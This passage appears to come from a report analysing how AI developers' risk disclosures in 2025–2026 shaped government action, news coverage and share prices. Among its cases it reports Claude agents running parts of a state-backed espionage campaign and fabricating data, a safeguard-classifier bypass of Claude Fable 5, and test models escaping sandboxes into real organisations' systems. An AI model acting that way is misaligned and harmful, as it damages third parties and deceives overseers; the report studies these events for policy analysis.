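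Mythos probably prompted the order Trump signed in June, though much of the order's content came from existing practice. Even *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (CSIS), which argues that little changed, traces the order to Mythos. It also suggests that the administration felt pressure to be seen to act. News coverage could have created that pressure even if officials first learned about the model privately, but nobody has shown how much the coverage mattered.

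April's events may also have shaped the Treasury's role. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws, although CISA has more cybersecurity expertise. CSIS links this choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Bessent's early involvement. But CISA had lost many staff, and the Treasury may simply have had more capacity.

### Why the order ended up voluntary

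The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

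Some in the administration had wanted stronger oversight. Hassett had suggested a system like the one for approving new medicines. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, an Axios article, quotes a source as saying that some people had pushed to make the review mandatory. Axios also described the version of the order that Trump abandoned in May as having stricter requirements.

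The abandoned draft probably did not make review mandatory, however. CSIS compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found that both relied on voluntary sharing and that the main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, and Cybersecurity Dive names the review period as the only significant difference. Mandatory review seems to have been a proposal that the administration rejected internally, not a rule that Trump nearly signed.

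Technology executives and some advisers had objected that 90 days was too long. Trump said he did not want to hinder America's lead over China and that the draft "could have been a blocker". A Chinese competitor would not be delayed by the review. Graham had estimated in April that other companies would match Mythos in six to 18 months. If a developer's lead is six months, a 90-day review uses up half of it and a 30-day review about a sixth.

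Companies can have reason to resist even a voluntary review. A developer that refused while its competitors took part would look reckless and might invite stricter rules later, so the length of the review matters commercially.

According to Axios' source, Sacks secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms, and he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the wording against mandatory licences. Sacks had believed Anthropic's warning in April but still opposed compulsory review in June, which shows that an official can accept a capability warning without wanting regulation.

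### A change of direction or continuity

Analysts disagreed about how much the order changed. Cybersecurity Dive called the order a "striking about-face", because on his first day in office Trump had revoked a requirement for developers to submit their safety tests to the government. The introduction to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, also describes a shift towards federal oversight. Nguyen argues that the access scheme matters because the government cannot assess capabilities that only the developers can see.

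CSIS says that worries about Mythos "have done very little to change the overall approach of the administration". The largest developers had already agreed to testing, participation remained voluntary, and the order begins with praise for the refusal to burden AI companies with regulation.

The two sides are mostly using different baselines. An order inviting the government to examine unreleased models is a real change from Trump's position in January 2025, but a modest extension of what the companies were already doing in May 2026. CSIS has the stronger case on the effect of Mythos, because the relevant comparison is with the policy just before the announcement. The warning attracted a lot of policy attention but led to few new obligations for developers.

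Ferren argues that the order may not reduce the danger much, because finding flaws is often the easy part and small organisations such as water utilities and school districts struggle to install fixes.

### What officials took from the documents

Warren's letter to Bessent, on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), gives clearer evidence than the order of which sources an official used. The order names no source and doesn't mention Anthropic or Mythos. For Mythos and its consequences, Warren cites eight press articles, three of them from *The New York Times*, and two of Anthropic's web posts. She cites neither the system card nor a government test of the model.

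| Subject | Anthropic's documents | Trump's order | Warren's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | "Reportedly" better than human developers |
| Systems at risk | Every major operating system and web browser | Government systems and critical infrastructure | Software that runs banks, power grids and governments |
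| Use for defence | The purpose of Project Glasswing | Early access for trusted partners | AI-assisted searches for flaws |
| Low rating for catastrophic risk | In the system card | Absent | Absent |

Warren, citing an article in *The New York Times*, left out Anthropic's exception for the most skilled people. Her description of the systems at risk also came from the newspaper. That description is a fair inference, since banks and power companies use the operating systems in which Mythos found flaws, but it sounds closer to a demonstrated attack on a bank than anything Anthropic reported. Bloomberg noted in April that none of Anthropic's examples specifically concerned financial institutions, although one browser attack could have let a hacker read data from a victim's bank.

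The citations show what Warren and her staff relied on in writing the letter, which may not be what first alarmed them. She uses Mythos mainly to criticise earlier decisions, including job cuts at CISA and a rule proposed in October 2025 that would limit bank examiners' powers. Mythos strengthened her case for changes she already wanted, much as a focusing event does in Birkland's theory.

Trump and Warren both took up Anthropic's capability warning, but neither repeated its judgement that catastrophic risks remained low. This is weaker evidence of selective reading than it appears, because the low rating did not cover cyberattacks. Both also kept Anthropic's argument that the same abilities could help defenders, which is a fairer test. The order's plan to give trusted partners early access closely resembles Project Glasswing, but the idea may not have come from Anthropic alone, because OpenAI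 had a similar programme.

State officials sometimes got their information less directly. On 28 April, California's emergency services office (Cal OES) circulated a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), that described part of Anthropic's warning "according to Palo Alto Networks". The company sells security software and was one of the 11 named Glasswing partners, so it had a commercial interest in how seriously readers took the threat.

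## Case histories: other reports, and some that drew little response

A leak, private briefings and news coverage all preceded most of the official reaction to Mythos Preview, so that case alone cannot show how much each mattered. Other disclosures involved only some of these, and officials reacted to them very differently.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its threat-intelligence report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the hackers GTG-1002 and describes them as a Chinese state-sponsored group.

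The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude searched networks for flaws, exploited some of them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking into it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

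The estimate seems to leave out a lot of human labour. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said that people had built the software and that this was the hardest part. In an invented example, the software takes 200 hours to build and each attack takes 100 hours, of which Claude does 85. Against one target, people do 215 of the 300 hours, or 72%. Against 30 targets, they do 650 of 3,200 hours, or 20%. "Largely autonomous" therefore describes the attacks better than the whole operation, though it fits the operation better the more often the group reuses its software.

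Unlike in the blackmail case, some of the exaggeration began with the company's own summary. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", but described both problems as occasional in a shorter web post with the same title. It also wrote in the post at first that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is far slower. A reporter working quickly from the post could have greatly overstated Claude's speed and made it sound more reliable than it was.

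The press also made mistakes. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had given that as the number targeted. The rest of the article explained the humans' part in the attacks better than Anthropic's post did. *The Wall Street Journal*'s headline, "Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks", was fair.

### From the report to a hearing

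Thirteen days after the announcement, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify. Its letter cites the *Journal* once and appears to take nearly everything else from Anthropic's report, whereas Senator Warren's letter about Mythos relied mostly on newspapers. The committee correctly wrote that the hackers had succeeded in several cases, and it mentioned that Claude had exaggerated its progress and invented credentials. Its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous" in its full title, which is more cautious than Anthropic's phrase, "without substantial human intervention".

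News coverage may still have alerted the committee, because the *Journal*'s story and the report came out on the same day. The committee also used the press by giving its letters first to Axios, which reported on them in *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). That article followed the official action, so a researcher would be wrong to count it as a cause.

Logan Graham testified in Amodei's place on 17 December. He told members that most of the attempted intrusions had failed, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He asked for more government testing of models, better sharing of threat information, and more help for defenders.

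IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reported that members focused on Anthropic's report but also raised causes of their own. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, criticised Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and called for a ten-year extension of a cyber threat information-sharing law due to expire the next month. Another Democrat, Delia Ramirez, submitted a statement on the government's use of facial recognition against immigrants.

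The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and the committee's letter describes a wider examination of all three subjects. The espionage report therefore better explains why the committee invited Anthropic than why it held the hearing.

### The missing technical evidence

Many security researchers were less impressed than Congress. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web domains and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Threat reports usually include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped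 up or how often people had to intervene. BleepingComputer headlined its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. This answers the complaint about usefulness, at least for those organisations, but not the complaint that nobody else could verify the story.

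Some doubts were about the hackers' motives. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers would more naturally have built something of their own than used an American model whose owner could watch them. She speculated that they wanted the publicity as a message to Washington, in which case the headlines would have been part of the attack's purpose.

### Murphy, LeCun and the question of motive

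The announcement also set off a public argument about regulation. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for tougher rules. Common Dreams reported that he considered the industry's own defensive measures insufficient. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* explains that LeCun thought the real aim was to shut out open models, which anyone can download and run.

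LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models. The campaign is weak evidence for restricting open models, because the hackers used a closed one. It could support an argument for closed models that would benefit Anthropic commercially, since Anthropic detected the hackers and banned their accounts only because Claude runs under its control. But Graham did not ask for limits on open models in his opening statement to Congress a month later, which counts somewhat against LeCun's theory. Compulsory government testing could still be harder for developers of open models.

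Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued instead that the report was good advertising, because Claude looks like the better product if Chinese hackers choose it over Chinese models. Her evidence is that earlier disclosures had not damaged Anthropic's reputation and had made it look more transparent than its competitors. This suggests that disclosure does the company little harm, but it does not show that anyone bought Claude because of it. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security consultant who had judged the report "90% Flex 10% Value", so not every potential buyer of security tools was persuaded.

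### Claude Fable 5, withdrawn after three days

The GTG-1002 report warned about what attackers had done, whereas the dispute over Claude Fable 5 began with a safety claim. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners. Anthropic claimed that Fable 5's safeguards reduced the model's risks to about the level of models already on sale.

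At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the order that made government reviews of new models voluntary.

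Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government held that the bypass gave Fable Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

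The way the safeguards work helps explain the disagreement. Small AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. A narrow bypass may only let through requests in this margin, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within the margin and noted that no tester had yet found a universal bypass.

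Officials seem to have asked whether the safeguards had failed, while Anthropic seems to have asked whether the failure gave attackers anything new. The safeguards could have failed without giving attackers anything new. Anthropic also argued that if developers had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, none of them could release anything. That is a good argument against acting on every bypass, but the government claimed this one was serious.

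### What each side made public

Anthropic published most of the technical evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed, as Anthropic's first statement had not, that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

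These tests are good evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because weak and strong models can both pass an easy test. To find out whether it was harmless, someone would have to use the same bypass on harder tasks and see whether Fable still refused. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described do not establish this by themselves.

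The government made much less public. Anthropic wrote that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company for its response to the problem and described a loss of trust. These complaints concern Anthropic's conduct and give little information about what the model could do. Officials had a reasonable motive for silence, since a detailed account of a working bypass would help people use it, but their silence left outsiders unable to judge their case.

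Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's summary of their findings, but if it is accurate, the government testers did not think the original safeguards were poor.

Critics outside the company also questioned the directive. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited regulation, objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, but the government had put no similar controls on that model. A defender could answer that a bypass matters more on a stronger model. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that called the action a significant new use of export powers, with consequences for other AI companies.

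The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, which sounds much more like licensing than the voluntary scheme in the June order.

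Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first of these, so a government that adopted the scale would be accepting much of Anthropic's side of the June dispute in advance.

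### How the government heard about the bypass

News coverage probably did not cause the directive. Fable had been available for only three days, and Amazon's report reached the government privately. The Executive Brief's *Andy Jassy tipped Scott Bessent, and Howard Lutnick pulled Anthropic’s frontier models* reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with the Treasury secretary after an already scheduled White House call. This account is second-hand, so the detail is less certain than Amazon's role, which Gold also reported.

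Months of stories about Mythos may have made officials quicker to see a national security problem in a bypass. But the government was also cautious about other models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". These requests look more like a general policy on powerful models than a response to stories about one of them.

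Coverage after the directive leaned towards Anthropic's version, perhaps because the company had published much more. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* put the company's explanation in its headline and quoted its statement at length, but quoted no officials. Coverage of AI risk can therefore be too reassuring, especially when the worried side keeps its evidence secret.

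### Test agents that entered real systems

In July 2026, developers began to disclose harm that their own tests had caused. OpenAI announced on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's working systems. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The company encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

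OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. Anthropic found its cases by looking through past tests, though readers who saw both stories could easily have concluded that such breaches were suddenly becoming more common. After July, the number of disclosures depended both on how often companies' agents had escaped and on how thoroughly the companies searched their records.

These incidents are harder to dismiss than the blackmail test. The developers had staged the tests, but the models entered the systems of real organisations, which could confirm or dispute a developer's account.

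The official response in the United States eventually included Senate and Federal Trade Commission inquiries and, in September, a White House accord with developers. The timing is weak evidence that the disclosures caused all of these actions. An agency may work on an inquiry for weeks before it becomes public, so a hoop test needs the date the inquiry began, not that of the first news story. The accord also came after OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical and Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development. The disclosures, the rating or the essay could have prompted the accord, and officials probably had several of them in mind.

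### Ratings that drew less attention

Before Astra, OpenAI had announced two other firsts under its Preparedness Framework, but officials responded to neither with anything like the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs or the directive against Fable. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites and carry out long tasks, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity.

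The wording may be part of the reason. OpenAI applied both High ratings as a precaution, without firm evidence that the models had reached the threshold. In September 2026, by contrast, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI also released both earlier models as ordinary products, and readers who see a developer sell a model to the public the same day may reasonably infer that the danger is under control.

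News of the biology rating also gave officials less to act on. When a model gets better at finding software flaws, bank supervisors and agencies like CISA know whom to ask for faster repairs. Few officials have an equally obvious task when a chatbot might help someone make a weapon. If this is why they reacted less, their response reflects what they could do about the danger more than how serious it was.

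Officials also saw Mythos, Fable and the breach of Hugging Face between OpenAI's first High rating in July 2025 and its Critical one in September 2026. Comparing the three announcements therefore cannot separate the effect of a more alarming word from that of growing anxiety about AI.

Threat-intelligence reports allow a closer comparison, because similar ones appeared within weeks of each other. The Stack pointed out that in October 2025 both OpenAI and the security company Volexity described hackers with suspected links to China who used AI. Volexity published indicators of compromise, and OpenAI matched the hackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic published neither in November, but the House committee's letter cites only Anthropic's report and the *Journal*'s story about it.

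Technical evidence evidently did not attract Congress's attention. Anthropic claimed to have found the first attack that AI had largely carried out by itself, while OpenAI had described basic prototypes of malicious software. If Anthropic's account is right, its case was more serious than OpenAI's. The committee may have responded to the novelty, or it may have correctly picked out the most serious of the three reports.

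### The cases side by side

The entries for news coverage in this table are rough judgements, not counts of articles.

| Case | Restricted release | Named victims | Private briefings | News coverage | Official act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | None | Yes, by Anthropic | Heavy | Bank meeting; June order |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | No | None; about 30 unnamed targets | Authorities and affected organisations | Heavy | House hearing |
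| Fable 5, June 2026 | Only for Mythos 5 | None | Yes, by Amazon | Heavy after the directive | Export controls |
| Test agents, from July 2026 | Does not apply | Hugging Face | Unclear | Heavy | Inquiries and accord, with several possible causes |
| Astra rated Critical, September 2026 | Partly | None | Government testing promised | Heavy | Accord the same month, link unproven |
| GPT-5.3-Codex rated High, February 2026 | No | None | Unclear | Light | None comparable |
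| ChatGPT agent rated High, July 2025 | No | None | Unclear | Light | None comparable |

The two fastest reactions, the bank meeting and the export controls, came after private contact with the government. The House hearing came 34 days after a public report. This fits the idea that officials act fastest on what someone tells them directly, although a hearing would take longer to arrange than a meeting anyway. An official response did not require a restricted release or named victims, since GTG-1002 led to a hearing without either.

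The table can't support much more than that, because it has seven cases and four possible causes, and the causes tend to occur together. For example, a developer that restricts a model usually briefs officials about it, and reporters find a restricted model more interesting.

### Why famous cases exaggerate the effect of coverage

People who study how coverage affects governments tend to start with cases like Mythos, which drew a lot of both coverage and government response. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome the study is supposed to explain. It leaves out reports that received coverage but no response, and those that received a response without coverage.

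A hypothetical set of 200 risk reports shows how misleading this can be. Twenty contain a severe finding and 180 contain a minor one. Officials ignore news coverage and act on 80% of the severe findings and 5% of the minor ones.

| Finding | Heavily covered reports | Of these, officials acted on | Lightly covered reports | Of these, officials acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 15 | 12 (80%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
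| Minor | 20 | 1 (5%) | 160 | 8 (5%) |
| All | 35 | 13 (37%) | 165 | 12 (7%) |

In this example, coverage has no effect on whether officials act, which becomes clear only when equally severe reports are compared. Across all 200 reports, officials act five times as often after heavy coverage because reporters and officials notice the same severe findings. Ignoring severity would lead a researcher to credit the coverage instead. A researcher who studies only the 13 reports that had both heavy coverage and an official response may make the same mistake, because every case will have headlines.

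Real coverage probably has some effect, as Andrew Bailey's remark about waking up to the news suggests. The example shows only that a list of famous cases would look much the same if coverage had no effect.

A disclosure that seems to have had no effect may have led to private requests from officials, because some official action never becomes public. The public knows that the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but might not have found out if OpenAI had quietly agreed and launched a few weeks late. The two High ratings in the table could also have had unreported consequences.

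A better study would start with a complete list of the system cards, threshold ratings and threat reports that developers published over, say, two years. Experts who had not seen the coverage would grade each finding for severity before the researchers looked up how the press and governments responded. The most informative reports would be serious ones that came out on the day of an election or a disaster, when editors had little space for them. If officials responded to those as often as to equally serious reports published on quiet days, coverage would matter less than the famous cases suggest.

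## Share prices on the day: three episodes of 2026

Share prices show investors' reactions within minutes, while official decisions often become public only days later. On three dates in 2026, shares fell after an AI developer's warning, and reporters linked the fall to the warning. But investors had several reasons to sell, most of which did not depend on believing that any model was unsafe.

### 27 March: a leaked draft

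Fortune's story about Mythos appeared at 10:27 pm New York time on Thursday 26 March, hours after the stock market closed. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in a draft post, credited the model with "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and cybersecurity. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and called it "a step change".

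Anthropic had not released the model or published a system card for it, so investors had only the leaked text, the company's brief confirmation and the coverage. The draft had been in a publicly searchable data store, but security shares reacted only after Fortune wrote about it, so coverage was probably necessary for the reaction. Unlike the *New York Times* article about EntreMed, however, Fortune's story contained new information, so the episode cannot show whether the headline moved prices further than the draft justified.

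Security shares fell on Friday, though the published figures vary widely with the time of day:

| Time on 27 March | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler | Global X Cybersecurity ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Largest fall reported | 7.8% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 11:15 am in New York | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.6% | Not reported |
| Close | 5.7% | Over 5% | Over 5% | 4.5% |

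The last column shows a fund that holds shares in many security companies. The falls before the opening come from Digital Today, the largest falls from Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, and the falls at 11:15 from Sharecast News (2026). The closing figures come from Bloomberg, as relayed in VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report*, except for CrowdStrike's 5.7%, which comes from the daily prices in Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026). Those prices may not be official closes, but they agree with Bloomberg's "more than 5%".

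The day's lowest price is never above the closing price, so a story that uses it makes the fall look larger. An article written in the morning also keeps its figures after prices recover. The headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike Slides 7% Today as AI Rivals Intensify Pressure* (2026) gives a fall more than a percentage point larger than the one at the close. Moadel (2026), in *Cybersecurity Stocks Take a Hit*, wrote that Palo Alto's shares "fell $146", which was presumably the price they fell to, since they had traded at about $157 three days earlier.

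The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, also fell that Friday, losing 1.7% as oil prices rose and investors worried that the Iran war would disrupt energy supplies for a long time, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). The security fund fell 2.8 percentage points more than the index. A proper estimate of the fund's abnormal return, the part that the market does not explain, would also allow for how sharply these shares usually react to market moves.

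CrowdStrike's fall was not unusual for that month. Its shares had lost about 5% on 20 March and again on 24 March, before Fortune reported on Mythos. Palo Alto's were down 4.2% on the 24th, according to MarketBeat. By 31 March, two trading days after the sell-off, CrowdStrike's shares were within 1% of their price before the leak.

### Competition or more attacks

Moadel wrote that investors saw a risk of competition from AI that would automate threat detection and turn expensive security products into cheap commodities.

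A model like Mythos could also help a security company if frightened customers buy more protection. Todd Weller, an analyst at the investment bank Stephens, said the market was "misinterpreting the news" and called the fall a buying opportunity. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) summarised Stephens' view that models like Mythos may increase threats rather than reduce the need for security.

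An invented example shows how these effects pull a company's share price in opposite directions. Customers spend $100 billion a year on security, and one company gets 10% of it, or $10 billion. A frightening new model then raises total spending to $120 billion. If AI tools also take a quarter of the company's market share, leaving it with 7.5%, its sales fall to $9 billion. If they take only a twentieth, leaving it with 9.5%, its sales rise to $11.4 billion. Its sales stay at $10 billion if it loses a sixth of its market share.

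Two investors who agree about how dangerous the model is can therefore disagree about whether to buy or sell. If both effects are large and cancel out, the price will hardly move even though everyone believes the warning. An investor who considers the model safe may still sell a company's shares because the model looks like a strong competitor to that company.

An earlier sell-off suggests that investors in March were worried mainly about competition. At 1 pm on 20 February, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws. Security shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). CTech reported that the Global X fund lost 4.9% that day, slightly more than on 27 March. Evidently, a new product could cause a fall of that size without a leaked warning.

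Several analysts thought investors were overestimating the competition. Barclays called the February sell-off "incongruent" because the tool did not directly replace the large security companies' main products, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. In March, the bank Berenberg estimated that helping developers write secure code accounts for only about 1.2% of the security market. Palo Alto's firewalls instead protect the systems on which finished code runs.

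Berenberg therefore called the broad sell-off "harsh", though it accepted that the news was bad for companies that manage software flaws, such as Tenable. Prices partly reflected this distinction. Tenable fell more than 13% at one point, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026), and was still down 8.3% at 11:15, when the three larger companies were down about 5.5%.

The optimists' argument is incomplete too, because more attacks help a security company only if its products can still stop them. VPN Central cited a concern in Barron's that stronger AI could overwhelm existing defences unless security companies adapt quickly.

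Some of the optimists also had money at stake. Joe Taigai of Equity Armor Investments asked why the best security companies would not be the ones to fight such a threat, but his funds held shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, has an obvious interest in a higher share price, but he backed his view by spending about $10 million of his own money on the company's shares during the dip.

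### 9 April: partners fall too

Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April, and security shares fell sharply on Thursday. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives these closing falls:

| Company | Fall on 9 April | Named Glasswing partner |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | 11.4% | No |
| Cloudflare | 8.6% | No |
| CrowdStrike | 7.5% | Yes |
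| SentinelOne | 5.4% | No |
| Palo Alto Networks | 3.9% | Yes |

The wider market rose that day, so it does not explain the falls. Partnership with Anthropic did not clearly protect companies, since CrowdStrike, a partner, fell further than SentinelOne, which was not one. Access to Mythos helps a partner repair its own software, but does not stop Anthropic from competing with that partner later.

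Shares in companies outside the security industry fell as well. Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, lost 11.8%, and ServiceNow, which sells software for office work, lost 7.9%. AlphaStreet's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Drops 5.6% in Broad Selloff* (2026) described pressure across the software sector rather than anything specific to CrowdStrike. A fear that AI will replace many kinds of software explains this pattern better than an expectation of more cyberattacks does. Snowflake and ServiceNow have growing security businesses, but expecting more cyberattacks would hardly make investors mark their shares down further than CrowdStrike's.

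The two-day delay is a reason to doubt that the announcement alone caused the sell-off. In February, shares had moved within minutes. This time, CrowdStrike closed at about $427 on the day after the announcement, well above its price at the end of March. Investors may have needed time to absorb the documents. CRN also mentions that analysts had recently given mixed assessments of how AI would affect Zscaler. Some investors may have been taking profits, because CrowdStrike had risen about 15% since 27 March. Even after Thursday's fall, it closed slightly above its price before the leak.

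News of the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs probably did not cause the fall, because it seems to have come out later. Bloomberg's report is dated 10 April, after the New York market closed on the 9th, although CNBC and NBC may have reported the meeting on the 8th. CRN, which drew on Reuters and Barron's, attributed the sell-off to Mythos's ability to find flaws and did not mention the meeting.

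Security shares then rose sharply in May. Webull (2026) reported that by 21 May the Global X fund had gained 26% since the start of the month, its largest monthly gain since it began in 2019. CrowdStrike had gained 46%. Investors may have come to agree with Weller that AI would increase demand for security, but good company results or a rising market could also explain the gains. Either way, the April prices were a poor guide to investors' views six weeks later.

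### 14 September: Amodei's essay

The September sell-off in AI and chip shares followed a series of warnings. Early in the month, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". On Thursday 10 September, Anthropic published a threat-intelligence report on people who had used Claude for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud.

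On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that within six to 12 months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", and called on developers to slow down. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. When markets reopened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world.

Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) and The Straits Times' version of the story, *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, give slightly different figures because prices were still moving. The ranges below cover both versions and show falls during the trading day, so the closing falls may have been larger or smaller.

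| Type of company | Example | Fall on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Runs large data centres | Meta, Amazon | Over 1.4% |
| Designs AI chips | Nvidia | 3.5–3.6% |
| Makes machines for chip factories | Lam Research, Applied Materials | 6–8% |
| Supplies power or power equipment | GE Vernova, Bloom Energy | 6.8–8.9% |
| Invests in OpenAI | SoftBank | Up to 13.2% |

The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell between 1.2% and 1.7%.

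These differences suggest that investors were worried about slower spending on AI. The largest American falls were among companies that depend on new factories and data centres. If investors had mainly feared lawsuits or accidents, shares in companies that offer AI to the public, such as Meta, should have fallen furthest.

Another invented example shows why the makers of chip machinery are so exposed. A chip company owns 100 machines and uses all of them. It buys 20 more if demand for chips grows by 20%, but only 10 more if demand grows by 10%. In the second case, chip sales are about 8% lower than in the first, but sales of new machines are 50% lower.

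Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, was worried about debt if the AI race slows. "Who pays for all that infrastructure?" she asked. Companies would still owe money on their leases, loans and power contracts. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank said that investors had priced in both strong demand and relentless technical progress, so even a possible delay could prompt them to sell.

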